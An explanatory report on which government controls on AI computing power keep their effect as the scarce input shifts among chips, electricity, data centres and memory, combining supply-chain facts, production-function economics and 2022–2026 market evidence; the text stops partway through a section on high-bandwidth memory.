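# Which controls on AI computing power still work when the scarce input changes

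## What AI development needs and how governments control it

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) system like those behind today's chatbots takes specialised chips, electricity to run them, data and skilled people. A government that wants to slow, steer or monitor AI development has to act through at least one of these inputs. Most of the controls that governments have adopted since 2022 target computing power, or "compute", which is the capacity of chips to carry out the arithmetic of AI. Engineers measure it in chips or in single arithmetic steps (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and both the United States and the European Union have tied legal duties to the amount of compute a developer uses to train a model.

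A ban on chip sales hurts a developer that is short of chips much more than one that has chips but lacks the power to run them. The scarcest input has changed several times since 2022, and this report covers which controls still work after such a change.

### The four inputs

A developer first trains a model and then runs it. Training means showing examples to a neural network and adjusting its many internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the examples well. Inference means running the trained model to answer users' requests.

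Training and inference both run on chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a frontier training run links tens of thousands of them, while a single copy of the finished model needs perhaps a few dozen. With enough users, inference uses more computing power in total than training. Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90 percent of its workload, though that figure dates from 2021, before ChatGPT.

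Both phases need electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip used as the field's standard unit of comparison, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's AI hardware, estimated in January 2026 that the global stock needs over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

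Data matters most in training. Once a model has learned from its text, images and graded answers, the developer can serve customers without using that data again. Paid workers produce a lot of this data, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the data-labelling market was worth $5 billion in 2023.

Skilled people design the network, write the code and keep the training run going. They also invent algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips and data. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, came from researchers who had about as much data and compute as their predecessors.

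How much a firm spends on each of the four inputs doesn't reliably show which one is scarce. A firm can spend heavily on something it can buy at will and be held back by a shortage of something cheap. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, but that alone doesn't show that compute is scarcer than skilled staff.

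### From chip design to cloud customer

The supply chain starts with design. Nvidia and its rivals lay out circuits with software from a few firms, including Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, as Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain* explains. Checking that a design works before manufacturing can take up to 70 percent of the effort, and SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* reports that the industry cannot hire verification engineers fast enough, which can limit the supply of chips. Estimates of Nvidia's market share vary with what is counted. IAPS puts it at 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts it at 65.5 percent for the last quarter of 2025, because it counts all the compute that five designers shipped, including Google's own chips.

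Turning a chip design into a working chip requires machines that very few companies can build. The hardest to copy is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and developing it took decades and billions of dollars. Fabrication with these machines is nearly as concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan fabricating an estimated 90 percent of leading-edge processors.

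A processor on its own would sit idle much of the time, waiting for data, so designers surround it with stacks of fast memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H100 has five or six active stacks, depending on the version, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Manufacturers then join the processor and memory into one unit, a step called packaging. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 2* lists TSMC, Samsung and the contract packager ASE among the firms with advanced methods for this step.

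Server makers then assemble the finished units into racks, and data-centre owners provide the building, power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Cloud customers, at the end of the chain, rent chips. Many well-known AI developers do this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the amount of compute that one H100 chip provides.) A rule on chip sales does not apply to a developer that rents chips unless the rule also covers renting. However, a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how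 long, whereas a chip seller can easily lose track of its chips after the sale.

### Why governments singled out compute

The policy case for compute owes most to Ben Buchanan, a scholar at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who later joined the Biden administration. CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020) opens with his summary of the field: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. Computer scientists had long divided their subject this way, and Sastry and colleagues credit T. Hwang with pointing to the importance of compute in 2018. Buchanan's contribution was to rank the three by their usefulness to a government.

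Buchanan's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Its training text, filtered down from almost a trillion words, and its algorithm, with 175 billion parameters, both drew attention. Neither would have been of any use without the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a day, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs, he applied the point to China, which had plenty of data and good algorithms but imported 84 percent of its chips. Firms in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Buchanan thought limits on this equipment were more promising than limits on chips, because a chip ban would shield Chinese chipmakers from Western competition and might help them in the long run, while the equipment was harder for China to develop itself.

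Sastry and colleagues later gave the preference for compute a more systematic footing. They name four properties. Compute is detectable, since large clusters fill industrial buildings and consume megawatts. It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same moment. It is quantifiable, because one can count chips and measure their speed. And its supply chain is concentrated. They score the other inputs, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same four properties:

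| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Algorithms score low because anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

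These scores are judgements from early 2024, and even the "high" ones come with conditions. Satellites can find data centres, but most large data centres do ordinary computing and look much the same from above as those used for AI. Outsiders can count chips only roughly because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) warns that there is less and less time to build controls into the hardware while chip manufacturing is concentrated enough to allow it.

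Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability, which makes that capability harder to detect and to withhold. They expect a small number of actors to keep building the best models as long as more compute keeps improving performance. If they are right, a control on compute can keep a rival behind the leaders for some time, but it cannot stop older capabilities from spreading. Buchanan's later position is also conditional. According to the summary in ChinaTalk's late 2025 interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, leadership in compute gives the United States time, but the advantage disappears without enough energy and enforcement capacity.

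### A bottleneck is not a measure of danger

In *The LLM Mirage* (LLM stands for large language model), Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticize how Washington used the triad. They argue that policymakers moved from claiming that training a frontier model takes a great many chips to claiming that a model is dangerous in proportion to the compute behind it. The first claim, about production, does not establish the second, about harm.

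Their best evidence is military work that no limit on large clusters will stop. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters on Nvidia Jetson Orin boards, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training models to identify the radar and missile components of American and allied destroyers, a task that also falls far below any frontier threshold.

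Heim and colleagues, who defend compute controls, conclude that the controls suit risks from a small number of compute-hungry models but work badly for narrow specialised ones. They cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level. Training it took less than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. Defenders and critics therefore agree on the facts about small models but disagree about whether large general models are dangerous enough to need separate rules.

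Gupta and Reddie also cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer trained it on chips that complied with US export rules. This example seems weaker. R1 is a large general model, and its training on permitted chips is as much evidence of what the rules allowed as of how little compute the training required.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, they had no fixed standard for defending a threshold when industry objected. The Commerce Department issued a worldwide framework for chip exports in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind it, citing burdens on business and diplomacy. A control can therefore fail for political reasons while the input it covers is still scarce. Gupta and Reddie say compute is not irrelevant, but they would rather have regulators test what systems can do and set thresholds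 from the results.

### Access restrictions and reporting duties

An access restriction keeps an input from certain users. The usual example is a refused export licence. A reporting duty allows the activity but requires someone to tell the authorities about it. In public debate, people tend to group both as "compute controls", although the two measures depend on different things.

A restriction works by creating a shortage or making one worse, so it must apply to an input that the target can't easily do without or get enough of elsewhere. If the target has a surplus or a decent substitute, the restriction has little effect.

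A reporting duty requires only that the use of computing power leave a trace. Cloud providers already record, for billing, which chips a customer uses, for how many hours, how the chips connect and how much power they draw. Heim and colleagues add that training and inference look different from outside, because a cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training from signals of this kind with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. The result holds for cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work.

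Power consumption is less precise evidence of AI training. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, which would be easy to miss next to a 25-megawatt cluster. Power readings also can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Still, outsiders with no legal powers can learn a fair amount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates the compute of five leading developers from power disclosures, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres.

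Ansari finds that existing reporting rules rely on figures that developers supply themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them. Reporting also doesn't prevent anything by itself. Some measures fall between reporting and prevention. For example, a rule that cloud providers must identify their customers produces information that a provider can use to turn a customer away, though the customer may then split the job among several providers.

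### Four questions about any control

Whether a control keeps its effect when the scarce input changes depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Is the input scarce for the party that the control targets?
2. How many suppliers are there?
3. How fast can the target replace the input?
4. Can the authorities see evasion?

A control on an input works only if that input is scarce in the country it targets. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2024 even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders of chips. This worldwide shortage is weak evidence that chips are the scarce input in a particular country, which may have stockpiled them or may be shorter of electricity.

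The number of suppliers determines how many governments and firms have to cooperate. EUV machines come from one company in one country, while public text on the internet has no meaningful number of suppliers. The number may also grow, and a restriction gives the target a reason to finance new suppliers, as Buchanan feared in the case of chips. How quickly the target can replace a restricted input is therefore a separate question. It can turn to a domestic supplier, rent what it may not buy, or use an algorithm that needs less of the input. Renting a foreign cluster takes far less time than building a chip industry. China set out to build one in 1977, expecting to compete internationally within several years, and its chips still trailed decades later.

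Export controls cannot prevent evasion on their own. Ansari notes that they assume someone can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect shipments that go through third countries, and stop a restricted party from renting equivalent capacity or combining weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Whether a reporting duty works depends mostly on whether somebody would notice a failure to report, since the duty still applies to a developer with more chips than it can use.

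## How a scarce input limits the value of the others

A developer that loses half its chips might lose almost half its output or hardly any of it, depending on how much it has of its other inputs and how easily they can replace chips. Economists model both factors with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function.

### The production function

With two inputs, the formula is:

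Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, such as the pace at which a developer improves its models. C is compute, and L combines everything else, namely electricity, data and skilled people. C and L are multiples of a starting amount, so C = 0.5 means half the original compute. The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to the rest. The exponent r is at most 1 and sets how easily one input replaces the other.

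The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), is the percentage by which a cost-minimising developer would raise its ratio of compute to other inputs if compute became 1 percent cheaper relative to them. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of economic arguments about AI, classes an exponent r of −0.5 (elasticity 2/3) as moderate complementarity and one of −5 (elasticity 1/6) as extremely strong.

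As r falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity falls to zero and the formula becomes Y = min(C, L). Economists call this fixed proportions, or Leontief production. Output equals the smaller input, and any surplus of the other is unused. A car factory with 90 engines and enough wheels for 100 cars can build only 90 cars, even if it gets more wheels.

At the opposite extreme, r = 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum, and a developer can always replace a lost unit of compute with a fixed amount of something else. As r goes to zero, the formula approaches an elasticity of exactly 1, the dividing line between the two extremes. There, halving compute reduces output by the same percentage no matter how much the developer has of everything else, whereas at any higher or lower elasticity the percentage depends on L.

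### A worked example

With a = 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.25, r = −3, and a developer with C = L = 1 has an output of 1. If a government halves the developer's compute, C^r rises from 1 to 8 and output falls to [4 + 0.5]^(−1/3), or about 0.61, a loss of about 39 percent.

Now suppose the same developer is short of something else, with L = 0.1. Its output is only 0.1260. Halving its compute lowers that to 0.1257, a loss of about 0.2 percent. Even unlimited compute would raise its output by only 0.03 percent.

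| Starting inputs | Cut in compute | Fall in output, elasticity 0.25 | Fall in output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, L = 1 | 50% | 39% | 27% |
| C = 1, L = 1 | 90% | 87% | 57% |
| C = 1, L = 0.1 | 50% | 0.2% | 40% |
| C = 1, L = 0.1 | 90% | 21% | 77% |

When the inputs are complements, a surplus of compute protects the developer only until the restriction removes that surplus. For the developer with L = 0.1, a 90 percent cut lowers compute to C = 0.1, where it is as scarce as everything else, and output falls by 21 percent.

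When inputs are substitutes, the pattern reverses. Losing compute hurts a developer more if it is short of other inputs, because most of its output came from compute. Substitution also gives only partial protection. At an elasticity of substitution of 2, a developer with plenty of the other inputs still loses 57 percent of its output when it loses 90 percent of its compute.

A government planning a restriction therefore needs to know both the elasticity and the target's current mix of inputs. Suppose a shortage of electricity holds a country's L at 0.1, and the government halves that country's compute. The restriction appears to fail. If the country then builds enough power stations to raise L to 1, its output rises to 0.61, compared with 1 if it had all of its chips, so the restriction now works even though the rule hasn't changed. Conversely, a new shortage of power or data can make an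 effective chip restriction irrelevant.

### Finding out which case holds

The shadow price of compute is the extra output that one more unit would bring, which equals a(Y/C)^(1 − r). At C = L = 1, compute and everything else both have a shadow price of 0.5. If L falls to 0.1 and the elasticity is 0.25, the shadow price of compute drops to about 0.0001 while that of everything else rises to 1.26, about 10,000 times that of compute. With an elasticity of 2, it would be only about three times that of compute.

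Nobody publishes shadow prices, but they can be inferred from how developers behave. A developer willing to pay double the list price for a chip must expect at least that much value from it. If a developer leaves chips in storage because it has no power to run them, those chips are worth almost nothing to it for the moment.

Spending is a more convenient guide, but it works only under certain conditions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a firm produces at the lowest possible cost, and doubling all inputs doubles output, then an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from 1 percent more of that input. Under these conditions, a firm that spends 60 percent of its research budget on compute would get 0.6 percent more research from 1 percent more compute.

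The rule assumes that the firm can buy as much as it likes at the market price. A developer under export controls may spend little on chips only because nobody will sell it any. The premium it would pay above the market price is then better evidence than its spending.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The gap between the three answers would give a rough idea of the elasticity. In the worked example, which starts from C = L = 1, doubling compute alone raises output by 21 percent at an elasticity of 0.25 and by 46 percent at an elasticity of 2, while doubling both inputs raises it by 100 percent in either case. Giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute would be more reliable, but expensive.

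### Weak links

Combining every input except compute into one quantity hides how those inputs can also limit one another. Economists who study automation therefore divide production into many tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft by Jones and Tonetti (2026), treats the tasks as complements and calls them weak links. If a firm could do every task but one in unlimited amounts, its total output would still equal its output of the remaining task.

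Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. The evidence for this number is indirect and comes from studies of how easily machines replace workers. One study reviews the earlier literature and arrives at 0.3, while others find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms that replace workers with machines can also change which tasks they automate.

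A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing had been a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share rose. The falling share fits an elasticity of substitution below 1. But this evidence covers the whole economy, and AI developers may be able to use extra compute in ways that a supermarket chain can't.

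Jones and Tonetti's historical accounting supports the same idea. They estimate that if American firms had kept improving their machines but had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. The tasks that people still do by hand soon limit the gains from better machines. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated, a step they call heroic.

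*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) calculates how much a laboratory gains from better machines, which include everything from microscopes to AI. In the short run, a small improvement in the machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending. If that share is 30 percent, machines that are 1 percent better speed up progress by 0.3 percent. Because research tasks are complements, the share shrinks as the machines improve, so each further improvement brings less.

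Breaking a single weak link can also do great harm to the whole system, as Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system, but export restrictions rely on the same property. A government doesn't have to restrict every input if it can find one that the target can't work without.

### Is compute a weak link in AI research?

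AI developers use compute to test research ideas as well as to train the models they sell. A chip restriction also slows the search for better algorithms if researchers need large experiments to learn anything, but it has little effect on that search if they can make up for the shortage by designing experiments more carefully.

The one direct attempt to measure this produced two opposite results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. The data run up to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An "intelligence explosion" is the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves at an accelerating rate.

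Their method follows from the CES formula. A laboratory that minimises its costs divides its money so that the last dollar spent on compute and the last dollar spent on staff add equally to its research. In the formula, this implies:

ln(compute / staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute)

The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line. It measures how strongly the laboratories increased compute per employee as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which would make compute and research staff strong substitutes.

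They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which they calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. They made this change because a trick that helps a small network can fail in a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow as models do. The estimated elasticity became −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of fixed proportions.

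Both results rely on the laboratories having spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. The price of a unit of compute fell steeply, and an input whose share of spending rises as it gets cheaper is a substitute for labor. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because the experiments kept getting bigger. Spending a growing share on something that is getting more expensive suggests that the laboratories couldn't do without it.

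Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, which is close to the reverse. Assuming the wrong ratio would change only the constant in the equation, and leave the estimates unaffected, if the true ratio was the same across laboratories and years, but if it varied, both estimates could be wrong.

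The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is a particular problem for the estimate near zero, because it means the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

The estimate of 2.58 has weaknesses. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in a different way, it fell to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements rather than substitutes. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this drop reverses the conclusion. They also note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for training compute should have left the estimate unchanged, but it fell to about zero. The evidence leans slightly towards complements, but it is much too weak for a government to base a policy on.

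Later work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model.

### Several bottlenecks in one loop

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a network of arrows, so they don't have to choose a formula for research. An arrow's strength is the percentage gain in one quantity from a 1 percent gain in another. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its arrows. If a 1 percent gain in algorithms adds 0.5 percent to capability, and a 1 percent gain in capability adds 0.4 percent to the pace of research,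 the loop has a strength of 0.2.

A shortage of a complementary input weakens one link in the loop, and therefore the whole loop. The scarce input could be human researchers, data, compute for experiments, compute for training, or compute for running AI systems that assist with research. Three of these five are compute, so a chip restriction can act at several points in the loop at once.

The restricted developer still has some choice about which work to cut. It can protect its next big training run by cancelling experiments, and if most research compute goes into experiments, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, it has a lot to cancel. Its next model would then show little sign of the restriction, but its progress in algorithms would later slow. An observer who judged the restriction by that one model would underestimate its effect.

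### How fast efficiency loosens a compute limit

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency doubles, the same capability takes half the compute. In the production function, efficiency multiplies C.

The developer in the earlier example with L = 1 has an output of 0.126 after losing 90 percent of its compute. A tenfold gain in efficiency brings its output back to 1. Another tenfold gain adds only 26 percent, because by then the other inputs have become the scarce ones. Efficiency therefore helps most when a developer is short of compute.

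Researchers disagree widely about the speed of these gains. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates, some of which cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a pretraining gain of a factor of 3 a year. For all stages of development together, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate a factor of 3.5 a year and Ho (2026) a factor of 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the speed depends on model size, with pretraining improving by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier.

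| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Years needed to offset a 90% cut in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small scale | 1.5× | 5.7 |
| Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Pretraining, all scales | 3× | 2.1 |
| All stages (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) | 3.5× | 1.8 |
| All stages (Ho) | 10× | 1.0 |

The last column assumes that the restricted developer gets every improvement as soon as anyone else does. Even then, it has only regained its old level of capability, while its unrestricted rivals have advanced past that level.

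The estimates differ so much partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually measure how far capability has improved, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The result depends on what counts as capability and on good figures for training compute, which have been scarce since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues give one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text. It fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

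### Will smaller developers catch up?

Heim and colleagues accept that greater efficiency makes older capabilities more widely available and erodes legal thresholds fixed in FLOP, but they expect a few leaders to keep the best models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with small budgets will approach the performance of the best models, even if the leaders' budgets grow exponentially.

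The argument begins with diminishing returns. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text by a number called its loss, and a lower loss is better. Gundlach and colleagues use this relationship, with C now in FLOP:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Ten times more compute removes only 30 percent of the part above that floor.

They then compare a leader with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every training run. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, and both developers benefit. The leader also raises its spending by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Its advantage in loss grows at first, peaks after a little over three years, and then shrinks as both approach the floor. After ten years the leader uses more than 300,000 times as much compute, but its advantage is less than half its peak.

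They conclude that restricting total compute "may not suffice to keep frontier AI capability from becoming ubiquitous". They see a limited "governance window" during which only large organisations have the best systems, and suggest that regulators may later have to turn to data, algorithms or research breakthroughs.

Evidence from real models supports part of this. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), the best have quickly approached the performance of the best models at any price. Those prices are for running a model, and Gundlach and colleagues call their data on training inconclusive. They had to use model size as a stand-in for training compute, and by that measure the gap between small and large models was constant or growing.

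Their model also gives the small developer two advantages that it may not have. An export restriction could deny it the yearly improvement in hardware. And algorithms may not improve as quickly at small scale as at large scale. All three of the researchers are also among the larger group behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which came out later in 2025 and found exactly such a difference. Putting both changes into their formula separately gives a rough idea of how much they matter:

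| Assumption | Largest gap in loss | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Small developer gets no better hardware | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5× a year for the small developer, 2.5× for the leader | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The gap still closes in every row because everyone approaches the formula's minimum value. But when algorithms improve more slowly at small scale, the gap after ten years is nearly three times as large as in the original model.

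Those who expect the leaders to stay ahead reply that efficiency gains also help developers with more compute. An advance that lets a small developer match last year's best model also helps a large one build a better model this year. This doesn't by itself refute Gundlach and colleagues, because the leader in their argument also benefits from every advance and always stays ahead. The reply is stronger if some algorithms work only with a lot of compute.

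Cunningham and colleagues illustrate that possibility with an extreme case, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose a free, public advance improves algorithms from A = 1 to A = 10. A developer with T = 10 goes from a capability of 10 to 100, while a developer with T = 1 stays at 1 because it has too little compute to use the advance.

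The real world is somewhere between this case and one in which everybody benefits equally, and where it falls may change. Cunningham and colleagues mention that algorithms may have favoured large scale because the industry was expanding its compute and looked for methods that could use it. A country cut off from chips would have good reason to look for methods that need fewer of them, but finding those methods would take experiments, which themselves require compute.

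The dispute also depends on whether a small difference in loss can make a large difference in practice, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that it can. For example, arithmetic makes up very little of the text a model has to predict, but a model that gets it right has learned the rules of arithmetic. In a contest such as a running race, a slight edge can decide who wins. They are also unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and error and can go beyond anything in human text.

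How much these gains undermine a restriction therefore depends on its purpose. A restriction aimed at a military rival can keep working as long as the remaining gap is large enough to decide contests. But if the purpose is to limit help with designing biological weapons to a few trusted people, the restriction fails once others can afford the compute for it, no matter how far ahead the leaders are by then.

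## Which input was scarce from 2022 to 2026

The largest AI developers ran short of chips in 2023, powered data centres in 2024 and 2025, and memory in 2026. These shortages overlapped, and two companies could be short of different things in the same month.

### Chips and their packaging, 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers soon wanted more chips than Nvidia could deliver. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated the wait at 8 to 11 months in late 2023. The bottleneck was packaging. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that TSMC could meet only about 80 percent of demand for CoWoS, its packaging method, and that catching up would take about a year and a half. By February 2024, UBS's estimate had fallen to three or four months.

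Memory was cheap in early 2023. DRAM is the working memory in every computer, and HBM is a stacked form of it. The price of South Korea's DRAM exports hit a low of about $7,400 per kilogram in January 2023. By August 2026 it had risen to $92,183, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *1公斤DRAM能換一斤黃金！南韓DRAM出口單價繼續暴增 漲幅比金價剽悍*. Price per kilogram is a crude measure, since newer chips hold more data for their weight. Still, a government choosing what to restrict by price in early 2023 would have passed over memory.

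### Power and finished buildings, 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in an interview that the chip shortage was easing and that companies would run into limits on energy before they ran out of money to invest. The property firm CBRE reported that only 1.9 percent of data-centre space in the main North American markets was vacant at the end of that year, a record low. A data centre also needs a grid connection and cooling before anyone can switch on the chips.

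At the end of October 2025, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. It was short of warm shells, the industry's term for finished buildings with power. At that moment, one more chip was worth almost nothing to Microsoft. His remark covers only Microsoft in late 2025, and he didn't say how many chips were idle.

### Memory, 2026

Memory went from a buyers' market to a shortage in about half a year. Nvidia opened talks about its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and early high-bandwidth memory (HBM) prices for 2026 were well below those of 2025. This account comes from *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* by TrendForce, a research firm that tracks the prices large customers negotiate. In the third quarter of 2025, cloud companies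 installed more AI servers than expected and began stocking up on DDR5, the current type of ordinary server memory.

TrendForce underestimated the price increases that followed. On 29 October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast increase in ordinary DRAM contract prices for the fourth quarter from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. The actual increase was 45–50 percent, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60 percent to 90–95 percent, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026), and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a further increase of 58–63 percent for the second quarter. Compounding the midpoints of the actual fourth-quarter increase and the two forecasts for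 2026 gives a price about 4.6 times as high after nine months.

Other measures give similar results. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, a 5.5-fold increase, according to TrendForce figures cited by the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that Counterpoint, another research firm, estimated that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 percent. Those estimates imply a roughly 4.5-fold increase in the average price. Manufacturers had a strong incentive to sell more at such prices, so the small increase in shipments suggests that they couldn't make more.

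Memory makers also sold their output years ahead. Micron committed all its 2026 HBM capacity under fixed-price contracts (Rojas 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). By August 2026, industry sources described 2027 memory capacity as sold out too (Han 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). In October, SK hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*).

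SK hynix (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that long-term contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its "sold out" claim also counts orders that customers were still negotiating. The company says those talks reflect real purchasing plans, but buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need, and SK hynix may gain from reporting strong demand, since its shares rose 11 percent after the results. Its operating profit is harder to dispute, at 80 percent of revenue, which means customers were paying about five times what the memory cost to make and sell.

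### Why one bit of HBM displaces three

HBM and standard DRAM are made from the same wafers, the discs of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips, or dies. A Micron executive cited by Rojas says that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, because of the extra stacking and bonding.

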